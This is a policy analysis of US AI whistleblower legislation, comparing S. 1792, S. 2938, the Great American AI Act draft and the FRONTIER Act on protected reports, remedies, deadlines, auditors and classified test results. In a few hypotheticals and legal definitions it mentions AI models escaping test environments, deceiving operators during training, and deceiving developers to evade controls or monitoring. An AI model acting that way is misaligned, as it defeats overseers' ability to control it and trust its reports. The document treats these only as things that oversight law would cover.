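### What the separate bill protects

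The U.S. Senate whistleblower bill protects reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no computing threshold, so it would also protect someone who works on a much smaller model.

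Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger standard the bill's defining feature. They compare it favourably with California's SB 53, which they say protects safety disclosures only when the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, groups that support the bill wrote that past whistleblowers often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

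The wording is narrower than these descriptions suggest, because it protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger but does not mention reports of the danger itself. If an engineer told her manager about a serious risk the day she discovered it and was fired the next day, the company could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond when she made her report. A judge might well reject that argument, since it would leave the most prompt reports unprotected, but Congress could rule it out by adding the danger itself to the definition.

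The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects them when they report to the Attorney General, the "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who the whistleblower reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act on the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press.

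A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor under the AIR21 procedure. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal district court, with a right to a jury. A successful worker would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

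Workers could misread the bill's deadlines. It sets limits of three to ten years for a lawsuit but no separate deadline for the complaint to the Department of Labor. Because the bill adopts the AIR21 rules, that statute's 90-day deadline would apparently apply to the complaint. The longer limits would not help a worker who missed it, because she can sue only after filing a complaint.

Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections had qualified as a report of an AI violation, the AIR21 test in S. 1792 would have put the heavier burden of proof on the company.

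S. 1792 creates no regulator and would not require developers to test models, report incidents or fix the problems employees raise. It also would not require any agency to investigate. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* groups the bill with the whistleblower laws for nuclear energy and airlines, but those industries already had federal safety regulators when Congress passed the laws. Under S. 1792 alone, an AI developer's employee might have to report to an agency with no power to demand documents or stop a model's release.

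### The attempt to use the defence bill

S. 1792 made little progress by itself. BillTrack50 lists seven sponsors, one more than when the bill was introduced, but as of May 2026 the last recorded action was its referral to committee a year earlier.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat and original cosponsor, tried to add the protections to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of this act every year, so senators often attach other measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment, SA 6115, as "nearly identical" to S. 1792 and saw it as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment newly covers contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them when Grassley introduced it.

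The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the two senators submitted SA 6115 on 24 June, along with more than 230 other amendments to the Senate's defence bill, S. 4784. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means it was on file but a senator would still have to call it up during debate.

That debate did not begin as planned. A motion to end discussion of whether to take up the defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). It needed 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* explains that the majority leader kept open the option of a second vote, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July.

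The House had meanwhile passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. The legislation was still pending on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to finish it without harming the AI chip industry.

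SA 6115 therefore appears to have stalled along with the bill it would amend. House and Senate negotiators could still put its text into a final compromise, even if the Senate never votes on the amendment. Employees would then have protection, but S. 2938 would still be a separate bill in committee.

### Which reports the two laws would protect together

S. 1792 protects reports of any federal violation connected with AI, so it would cover reports that a company had breached any duty in a testing law. If both bills passed, they would protect an employee who reported that her company had refused to join the programme, withheld material the Secretary requested or released a model while in breach of either obligation. She would not have to show that the model was dangerous. They would also protect a report that the company had answered a request for its newest model by sending the weights of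 a weaker one.

Some of these duties are vague. S. 2938 requires developers to "participate" in a programme that will "offer" testing, but does not say whether they must submit every covered model. If a company joined but kept one model out of the tests, S. 1792 would protect an employee who reasonably believed that this broke the law, even if a court later decided otherwise.

The following table applies the two bills to six possible reports.

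| What the employee reports | Would it breach the testing law? | Would S. 1792 protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds weights or data that the Secretary requested | Yes | Yes, as a violation of federal law |
| The developer releases a covered model without joining the programme | Yes | Yes, as a violation of federal law |
| Government testers find a serious hacking risk, and the developer releases the model unchanged | No | Probably, as a failure to respond to a danger |
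| A model escapes its test environment, and the developer keeps quiet | Only if the Secretary requested information that covers the escape | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger and the developer failed to respond properly |
| Weak security could let thieves copy the weights | No | Yes, as an AI security vulnerability |
| A model could damage competition or civil liberties without anyone breaking the law | No | No |

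In the hacking example, the testing law would help in another way. Releasing the model would still be legal, so the employee would have to rely on the danger standard. But the programme's formal report would identify the risk and might recommend safeguards. If the company ignored the report, she would have much better evidence than her own judgement that there was a "substantial and specific danger" and that the company had failed to respond.

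S. 2938 counts significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets as an adverse incident, but the danger standard in S. 1792 covers only public safety, public health and national security. An employee could therefore lose her job for reporting a harm that the government would test for under S. 2938.

The testing law would also affect what an employee could safely hand over. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers a confidential disclosure to a government official only if its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who discloses internal records because she thinks a model is dangerous might not qualify. If the Secretary had requested those records and her company was hiding them, she would be reporting a suspected violation and would have a much stronger claim to immunity. Immunity also matters under S. 1792, which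 protects employees from retaliation only for a "lawful act".

At the same time, companies would have more reason to silence employees. Based on Ganz and Koch's figure for median engineering pay at Anthropic, double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $1.1 million if it included equity. That is about the minimum fine under S. 2938 for a single day. A company that concealed a breach for a month would avoid at least $30 million in fines. Compensatory damages could make retaliation more expensive, but the worker's remedy would still be much smaller than the penalty her report might trigger.

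The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would then have no programme to participate in, and the list of breaches employees could report would shrink again. S. 1792 has no sunset clause, so its protection for reports about dangers and security lapses would continue.

### Whether the Department of Energy could receive a report

The Department of Energy would probably be a lawful recipient of whistleblower reports under S. 1792, although the bill does not name it. The bill allows reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which does not have to be one that regulates AI. The department is already a regulator, setting efficiency standards for appliances and safety rules for its own nuclear sites. S. 2938 would also let the department demand information from developers, and would prohibit them from deploying a model after refusing.

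An employer could still argue that the testing programme is not regulatory, because its stated purpose is to give Congress data and most of its output would consist of reports and recommendations. An employee who wrongly assumed that the programme qualified might not be protected. The whistleblower bill's "reasonable belief" standard covers her view of the conduct she reports and of a colleague's authority to deal with it, but it does not expressly cover a mistake about whether an outside body qualifies. The Attorney General and members of Congress are safer choices because the bill names them, though they may have less technical expertise.

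Independent assessors pose a more serious difficulty. The programme could use them for some evaluations, and contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. An engineer who speaks to a laboratory scientist testing her company's model might assume that she has told the government. The company could argue that the scientist works for a contractor, so the engineer never reported to an agency. The engineer would have a good reply if the scientist was acting for the department, but she might have to litigate the point.

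A report to the department would be far more useful under both laws than under S. 1792 alone. Suppose the engineer reports that her company has a record of a model deceiving its operators during training. The Secretary could request the record as information necessary for the programme. If the company refused, it could no longer deploy the model lawfully and would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would have no such power without S. 2938.

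But the department would not have to do any of this. Neither bill requires it to acknowledge a report, investigate it or keep the employee's identity confidential. The department might not learn that a company had punished an employee for speaking up. S. 1792 adopts the AIR21 procedure but replaces notice to the FAA with notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer, and does not require notice to an AI oversight body. The testing programme could therefore continue to rely on false test data while the Department of Labor investigated the dismissal of the engineer who had exposed it.

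### Classified test results

Classification would complicate the most important whistleblower reports. S. 2938 calls for classified testing, sensibly, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. S. 1792 protects only lawful acts and has no clause on classified information. Disclosing it without authorisation is often a crime, so an employee who gave classified results to someone without clearance could lose her protection and face prosecution.

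S. 1792 protects internal reports to supervisors, but a supervisor without a security clearance could not lawfully receive classified test results. Many AI engineers are foreign nationals, who generally cannot hold a US clearance, so a company might have only a few people who could discuss the results. Members of Congress have access to classified information because they hold office, but most of their staff need clearances. Congress and the executive branch have long disagreed about whether an employee may take classified information to a member without permission.

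The Department of Energy would be the most practical recipient in these cases because it would already have the results, so the employee would not need to repeat them. She could report that the company had released the model unchanged, or had submitted a different version for testing, and cleared officials could compare this with their own findings. A company's internal evaluations would not normally become classified just because the government had run classified tests on the same model. Nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can restrict information on that subject even when a private company produces it.

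The problem would return if the company dismissed her and she sued. To show that her employer had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, she might need the government's test report. S. 1792 gives her a jury trial but has no procedure for using classified evidence, and the government could ask the court to exclude the report on national security grounds. If the court agreed, she could not use the best evidence for her claim. Congress could reduce these risks by naming cleared officials who may receive classified reports, stating that disclosure to them is lawful, and requiring an unclassified summary of each test report that an employee could use in court.

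## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

The Senate bills of 2025 kept oversight and whistleblower protection separate, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combines them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which invites comments before anyone introduces a bill. On 4 June, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that Congress should build one clear national framework for AI.

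In *Congress Should Do Something*, first published in Lawfare, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but opposed passing it as written, mainly because it would displace too much state law. He also objected to section 113, the whistleblower section, which closely resembles Grassley's bill but defines "AI violation" more narrowly.

### The duties around the whistleblower section

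The draft would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, the oversight body for frontier AI. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives CAISI's current appropriation as $15 million.

A company's duties would depend on its revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. For a "large frontier developer," the revenue threshold is $500 million. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its model was.

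Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

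All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, would have to publish a report with each new model. The report would include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework, and the developer could not knowingly misstate the risks or how it handles them. Developers would also have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, which in this draft includes the failure of a model's safeguards. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the 24-hour report would go to CAISI, but the bill text does not send it there.

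Large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the IVO would check whether the developer had complied with these duties and whether its safeguards were adequate. The developer would have to give the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff. An IVO that found a breach posing an imminent catastrophic risk would have seven days to refer it to the U.S. Attorney General.

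The Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation and court orders to comply. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and bring their own enforcement actions.

These duties would greatly widen the range of legal violations that employees could report. In 2024, OpenAI employees had to present broken safety commitments as a fraud on investors. Under the draft, failing to follow a published framework would itself violate federal law. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, whose company misdescribed its cyberattack tests, could report a violation if the false description appeared in the model's published report.

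A vague framework would give employees less to report, because it contains few promises that a company could break. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks. Stricter standards would improve public disclosure and widen the range of reports that section 113 protects.

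CAISI would have to open a confidential channel within 180 days for developers and members of the public to report incidents. An employee could presumably report as a member of the public, but the director would be required to review only developers' reports and could choose whether to review any others. The channel would cover only critical safety incidents, so an employee who knew that a published risk assessment was false would have to contact CAISI some other way, without the channel's confidentiality rules.

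### The terms of section 113

Section 113 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as any person or organisation engaged in commerce that pays such an individual for work. The ban on retaliation would therefore apply to far more than the "AI companies" described in the sponsors' summary, including a bank that uses AI to approve loans and a hospital that uses it to read scans. The section has no computing or revenue threshold, so a start-up too small to count as a frontier developer would still be an employer.

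The section forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower, directly or indirectly, or to discriminate otherwise in the terms of employment or "post-employment". The term "post-employment" helps people who have already left, for example if a former employer blacklists them. It is less clear whether the section forbids suing a whistleblower for breach of a nondisclosure agreement.

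An "AI violation" is any violation of federal law, or of related rules and regulations, that concerns the development, deployment or operation of AI. The section also protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes the conduct is a violation. It also refers to disclosures protected under the federal employees' statute, but the effect of that reference is uncertain.

The draft lets a whistleblower report to the same recipients as Grassley's bill does: the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress, or a suitable person inside the company, but not the press. The section does not limit agencies to federal ones, so a state attorney general would probably also qualify. It also protects people who start, testify in or assist an investigation by an agency or Congress.

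A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor under the AIR21 procedure. The department tells the employer what the complaint alleges and summarises the evidence, then has 60 days to hear the employer's response and investigate (OSHA, 2003). As in Grassley's bill, the worker could take the case to a jury in federal court after 180 days without a final decision, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defends this route as a protection against long administrative delays. If the department decides in time, however, the section gives her no right to start again before a jury.

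Moving to court could also make a worker's case harder to prove. The draft applies AIR21's burdens of proof to a "complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor", but its provisions on lawsuits do not mention them. Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law, expressly applies those burdens in court too. An employer sued under section 113 could argue that the worker must meet a stricter test by proving that the company would have kept her if she had not made the report. She could reply that Congress would not have meant to penalise her for the department's delay. Adding a sentence to the draft that specifies the burdens of proof in court would settle the matter.

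As under Grassley's bill, AIR21's 90-day deadline would apparently apply to the complaint to the department. The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, says the period runs from the date the employer made the decision and communicated it to the employee.

The time limits for a lawsuit are six years from the retaliation and three years from when the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. The text joins these limits with "or", so passing either one would bar the suit. A worker who discovered the facts five years after the retaliation would have only one year left to sue. A further limit of ten years would then have no effect, because the six-year limit would expire first.

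A whistleblower who won would get the remedies in Grassley's bill, including reinstatement and double back pay, and the department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. The draft also has the same ban on contractual waivers and forced arbitration.

### Whether the draft protects warnings of danger

Section 113's definition of "AI violation" omits the danger standard in Grassley's bill. But the section also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Paragraph (8) protects federal employees who disclose violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". If section 113 extends that list to private employees, it protects warnings about dangerous models even when nobody has broken the law.

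The words "any other" support this reading, because they imply a category beyond AI violations. Federal employees already have the protection of paragraph (8), and section 113 deals mainly with private employers, so an employee could argue that the reference would have almost no purpose unless it applied to private-sector employees. On this reading, the draft would protect more than Grassley's bill in one respect, because that bill covers a failure to respond to a danger but does not mention the danger itself.

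A company would answer that a disclosure "under" paragraph (8) is one that the paragraph covers, and the paragraph covers only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. The U.S. Code tests their belief by what an informed observer could conclude from "the actions of the Government", and an engineer reporting on a private laboratory does not fit that test. The company could also point out that the reference would still have a modest purpose if a court read it narrowly. If a scientist reported misconduct while working at CAISI and later joined an AI company, the reference would stop her new employer from punishing her for the earlier disclosure.

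The broad reading would also have effects far outside AI. Paragraph (8) covers a violation of any law, and section 113 covers almost every employer in the country. If the reference brought the whole list into the private sector, it would protect a bakery worker who reported a hygiene violation to a regulator, or a clerk who complained to her supervisor about gross waste at a furniture company. Courts are reluctant to find that Congress made such a large change through a brief cross-reference. A judge could restrict the reference to AI because the section's title refers to "AI whistleblowers", but the operative text contains no such restriction.

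The sponsors' explanation favours the company, because the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes section 113 as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention danger. Bullock reads the section the same way, though he does not discuss the cross-reference. An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law would have a reasonable argument under section 113, but she could not be sure of winning. Even if she won, the section would protect fewer kinds of warning than Grassley's bill, because the borrowed standard covers public health and safety but not national security.

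It is similarly unclear whether paragraph (9), which protects federal employees who refuse orders that would require them to break the law, applies to private employees. If it does, it would help an engineer whose manager told her to falsify a risk assessment. Section 113 does not otherwise protect refusal, though she might still be able to report the order to someone in authority and claim protection for the report.

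Congress could remove the uncertainty by writing the danger standard into the definition of "AI violation" and limiting it to dangers connected with AI.

### Reports to a private auditor

Section 113 does not list IVOs among the permitted recipients, even though an IVO would be the easiest outsider for many employees to approach. Its auditors would visit regularly, understand the technology and have a right to interview staff.

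An IVO is not a government agency. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes IVOs as "private organizations" and presents their agility as an advantage over a federal regulator. An employee would have only a weak argument that an IVO is an "appropriate regulatory official". An IVO has a federal licence and can refer cases to the Attorney General, but governments license many private professionals without making them officials.

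She would have a better chance under the provision for internal reports, which covers disclosures to another individual "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct. An IVO's auditor might qualify because the developer hires the IVO to investigate compliance. The developer would reply that the draft requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, so their auditors do not work for the developer in the ordinary sense. The reasonable-belief standard would apply to whether the auditor had authority to investigate, but perhaps not to whether the auditor worked for her employer.

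The provision on assisting investigations also may not apply, because it covers investigations by agencies, the Department of Justice and Congress, and a routine IVO audit is none of these. If CAISI ordered a special audit after an incident, the employee could more plausibly argue that she was assisting a government investigation.

The AIR21 statute, as OSHA reproduces it, would cover this situation better. It protects an aviation worker who has provided information to the employer or the federal government, has "caused" someone else to provide it, or is about to do either. An engineer who told an auditor about a hidden incident, expecting the auditor to tell CAISI, would fit that wording well. Section 113 adopts AIR21's procedure but not its definition of protected conduct. It protects only "providing" information to the listed recipients, and does not expressly protect someone dismissed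 the day before she contacts CAISI.

The gap is hard to justify because the draft would make developers give IVOs access to their personnel. Suppose an auditor asks an engineer whether the company ran every test described in its framework, she truthfully answers no, and the company dismisses her. The dismissal might help show that the company obstructed the audit, which could lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the government would receive that money, and the engineer might have no claim under section 113. She would be safer if she also sent her answer to CAISI, but she might not know to do so.

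Section 113 would only partly protect auditors. An IVO counts as its auditors' employer because it pays them, so an auditor it dismissed for reporting a developer's violation to CAISI could bring a claim against it. If the developer instead ended the IVO's contract, section 113 would probably not help, because it protects individuals and the contract is with a firm. The developer would also have a financial hold over the IVO because it chooses and pays the IVO. CAISI could use its licensing rules to reduce that pressure, for example by requiring developers to explain a change of IVO. Adding licensed IVOs to section 113's list of recipients would protect the engineer but would not solve this problem.

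### CAISI's absence from retaliation cases

Section 113 gives CAISI no role in retaliation cases. Like Grassley's bill, it omits the AIR21 rule that the Department of Labor must notify the safety regulator of a complaint, so nobody would have to tell CAISI about one.

If an engineer told her manager that the company had missed the deadline for reporting a theft of weights, and the company then dismissed her, her complaint would describe both the dismissal and the theft. The Department of Labor would learn about the theft within 90 days if she filed on time, and the company would receive a summary of her evidence. CAISI, which has the expertise to investigate, might never learn about the theft. Copying the complaint to CAISI would take little effort, but the law would need to keep the engineer's identity confidential within the agency.

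CAISI might also be able to look for retaliation through audits. The draft lets CAISI's director order a special audit of a large developer to "verify compliance with this Act", which includes section 113. But the draft defines an audit as covering only compliance with the transparency and audit sections and the adequacy of safeguards, so a developer could object to an audit of its treatment of whistleblowers. The regular audits do not cover section 113.

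Section 113 also has no civil penalty. The fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to breaches of the transparency and audit sections, so neither the Attorney General nor CAISI could seek one for retaliation. A company that dismissed several whistleblowers would owe a remedy to each one who won their case, but would not be fined for the pattern.

Employees' reports could still be especially useful to CAISI. If a company gives CAISI information under the centre's general duties, the draft would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the activity concerned. The restriction covers information from companies and other organisations, but not from individuals acting on their own account. CAISI and other agencies could therefore act on a document from an engineer that they could not use if the company had supplied it voluntarily. The draft does not explain how this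 restriction fits with the mandatory audit and incident reports, which the government would need to use for enforcement.

### What employees could report after three years

Section 113 has no sunset clause, but most of the duties that make it useful in practice do. The table below shows the main dates in the draft.

| Time after enactment | Change under the draft |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Deadline for establishing CAISI in its new form |
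| 180 days | Deadline for opening the incident-reporting channel |
| 1 year | Deadline for large developers to publish frameworks and hire IVOs |
| 3 years | CAISI, the transparency duties, the audits and the preemption of state law all end unless Congress renews them |
| After 3 years | Section 113 continues |

The framework and audit requirements would therefore be in full force for only two years. With audits due every six months, a large developer would undergo about four audits before the requirement ended. The number could be lower, because CAISI would first have to write licensing rules and approve enough auditors.

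After the duties expired, section 113 would still protect employees who reported an "AI violation", but far less conduct would violate federal law. The expired provisions would no longer require a developer to follow its framework, publish risk assessments or disclose a loss of control. An engineer who reported any of these failures to the government might therefore not be protected, even though the same report would have qualified before the duties expired.

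Employees could still report fraud, illegal discrimination by AI systems or breaches of export controls. Export controls can matter a good deal for frontier models. Bullock recounts that on 12 June 2026 the government used them to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. An Anthropic employee who reported a breach of such an order would be reporting an AI violation whether or not the draft's transparency rules were in force. A listed company that hid a serious incident from investors might also breach securities law.

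Reports made after the law expires about earlier misconduct should also qualify. If a company illegally concealed an incident in the second year, an employee who revealed it in the fourth would still be providing information about a violation of federal law. A general federal statute normally keeps penalties incurred under a temporary law enforceable after it expires, so the government could still have a reason to investigate.

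Section 113 would not cover reports of state AI law violations, because an AI violation must involve federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify the same gap in Grassley's bill and want protection for employees who report such violations. Under the Great American AI Act, the gap would matter most after the third year, when the preemption would end and state AI laws could take effect again. State law might then be the main source of safety duties, and employees who reported violations of it would have to depend on whatever protection their state provided.

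If Congress made section 113 temporary as well, employees would lose protection for reports about fraud and other continuing offences. Renewing the transparency and audit duties would keep more reports protected, but Congress would have to act before each expiry. An express danger standard would be more durable because it would protect reports of danger even after the regulatory programme ended.

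### The critics' proposed repairs

Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect" and wants the draft to match Grassley's danger standard. He argues that section 113 adds little for reports of lawbreaking, because state laws already protect them, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. He is largely right about what employees may report, but he underrates the remedies. Section 113 would cover independent contractors, provide twice the lost pay and override arbitration agreements across the country. States have little power to override those agreements, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally prevents states from singling them out. Bullock accepts that a flawed federal provision is marginally better than none.

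He also criticises the audit section because it does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an IVO finds. That weakness would reduce whistleblower protection. If management ignored an auditor's recommendation for stronger safeguards, an employee who reported this might not be reporting a violation. If the recommendations were enforceable, ignoring them would be a violation she could report, even if Congress did not add a danger standard.

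In an August 2026 Tech Policy Press article, Sayidali and colleagues describe three gaps in the pending bills, including the Great American AI Act. The bills would make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not forbid companies from imposing one. An employee may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may fear an expensive lawsuit even if she expects to win. A Government Accountability Office report in March found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting for this reason.

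Sayidali and colleagues propose copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation merely to impose an agreement that silences whistleblowers. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. For the rule to work in the Great American AI Act, Congress would have to empower an agency to enforce it, because section 113 relies entirely on individual claims. IVOs could help by checking employment and exit agreements, since large developers must already let them see unredacted records.

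The draft also leaves out unpaid outside testers. Section 113 applies only when an employer pays the whistleblower for work, so it excludes an academic who finds a dangerous flaw using free access from the company. The company could close her account after she reported the flaw, and she would have no claim. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may have good reason to cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, but worry that it could use those terms to punish an inconvenient finding. Congress could cover invited testers without protecting everyone who probes a model, and could let the company defend itself by showing that it would have closed the account anyway.

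A freelance tester whom the developer pays directly would be covered as an independent contractor, but someone employed by an outside evaluation firm would normally have a claim only against that firm. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to cover evaluators whom companies contract to test frontier models, and section 113 needs the same change.

The remaining gap is equity, which companies can use to pressure employees even after they leave. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often depend on sales that the company organises. Section 113 does not list cancelling equity as a form of retaliation. Its ban on discrimination in "post-employment" terms gives a former employee a good argument against cancellation, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of private shares too speculative. They propose adding a sentence that expressly forbids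 companies from taking back equity in retaliation.

Congress should also specify whether lost equity counts as back pay, because section 113 doubles only back pay. Based on Ganz and Koch's pay figures for Anthropic engineers, double back pay for a year would be about $1.1 million if equity counted, but between about $480,000 and $620,000 if only cash did. If equity did not count, an employee could still seek its value as compensatory damages, but the court would not double it.

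Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office has defended the draft in general terms, saying it would turn leading state protections for whistleblowers into national standards. That is doubtful for reports of danger, since California's SB 53 expressly protects some warnings of catastrophic risk and section 113 may not protect any. Bullock reported in July that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix both the whistleblower section and the weak enforcement of audits. The successor bill that appeared that month reportedly dropped section 113.

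## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-oversight provisions as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the draft's safety frameworks, incident reports and private auditors, and adds a power to suspend a dangerous model. It omits section 113, the draft's whistleblower section. None of the bill's nine sections forbids an employer to punish a whistleblower, gives a dismissed employee a remedy or limits nondisclosure agreements.

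### How the bill differs from the draft

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
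| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The lowest tier has no revenue threshold, so a laboratory that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would now have some duties. The higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still avoid the top tier. With revenue below $50 million, it would avoid the middle tier too. No framework or audit rules would then apply to it, so its employees would have no breaches of those rules to report.

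A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would run the system. The draft had put CAISI in charge, with $100 million a year. The bill does not mention CAISI and authorises no money for the new office. The fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering large developers.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the draft's 15 days. New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An engineer's written warning could therefore start that period, and it would later be evidence of what the company knew.

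The bill also changes the draft's definition of an incident. It adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It drops the failure of a model's safeguards.

Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. Outsiders would find these summaries hard to check because they may cover models the company has never released. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the public reports on new models but not these summaries, which would still fall under the general law against lying to federal agencies.

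The largest addition is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

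Unlike the draft, the bill has no sunset clause, so both its duties and its preemption of state law would be permanent.

### The missing whistleblower section

The sponsors' section-by-section summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, does not mention whistleblowers or give a reason for dropping section 113. The press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the sponsors may intend to put whistleblower protection in a later bill.

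Committee jurisdiction is another possible reason, though both explanations are guesses. The House referred the bill to its commerce and science committees. An employment provision that the Department of Labor enforces could also have brought in the committee responsible for labour law, giving one more chair the chance to delay the bill.

Even without section 113, the bill would widen what employees could report under other laws. California's general whistleblower statute would protect an engineer who reported that her company had missed the 72-hour deadline. Grassley's bill, if Congress also passed it, would protect the same report nationwide.

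The Under Secretary might also be able to restore some protection by regulation. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must describe how a company handles incidents and the internal governance it uses to carry out the framework. The regulations could arguably require every framework to include an internal reporting process and a promise not to retaliate. Since large developers must comply with their frameworks, one that broke the promise would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But only federal and state attorneys general could enforce the promise, so the employee would have no claim of her own. A developer could also object to such a regulation because the sponsors' summary calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

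### What the reporting channel offers an employee

The bill keeps the draft's confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents from "a frontier developer or member of the public", and puts the Under Secretary in charge of it. The Under Secretary must still review every report from a developer but only "may review" those from the public, including employees who report without their company's authorisation. An engineer who reported stolen model weights without authorisation would therefore have no more right to a review than any other member of the public.

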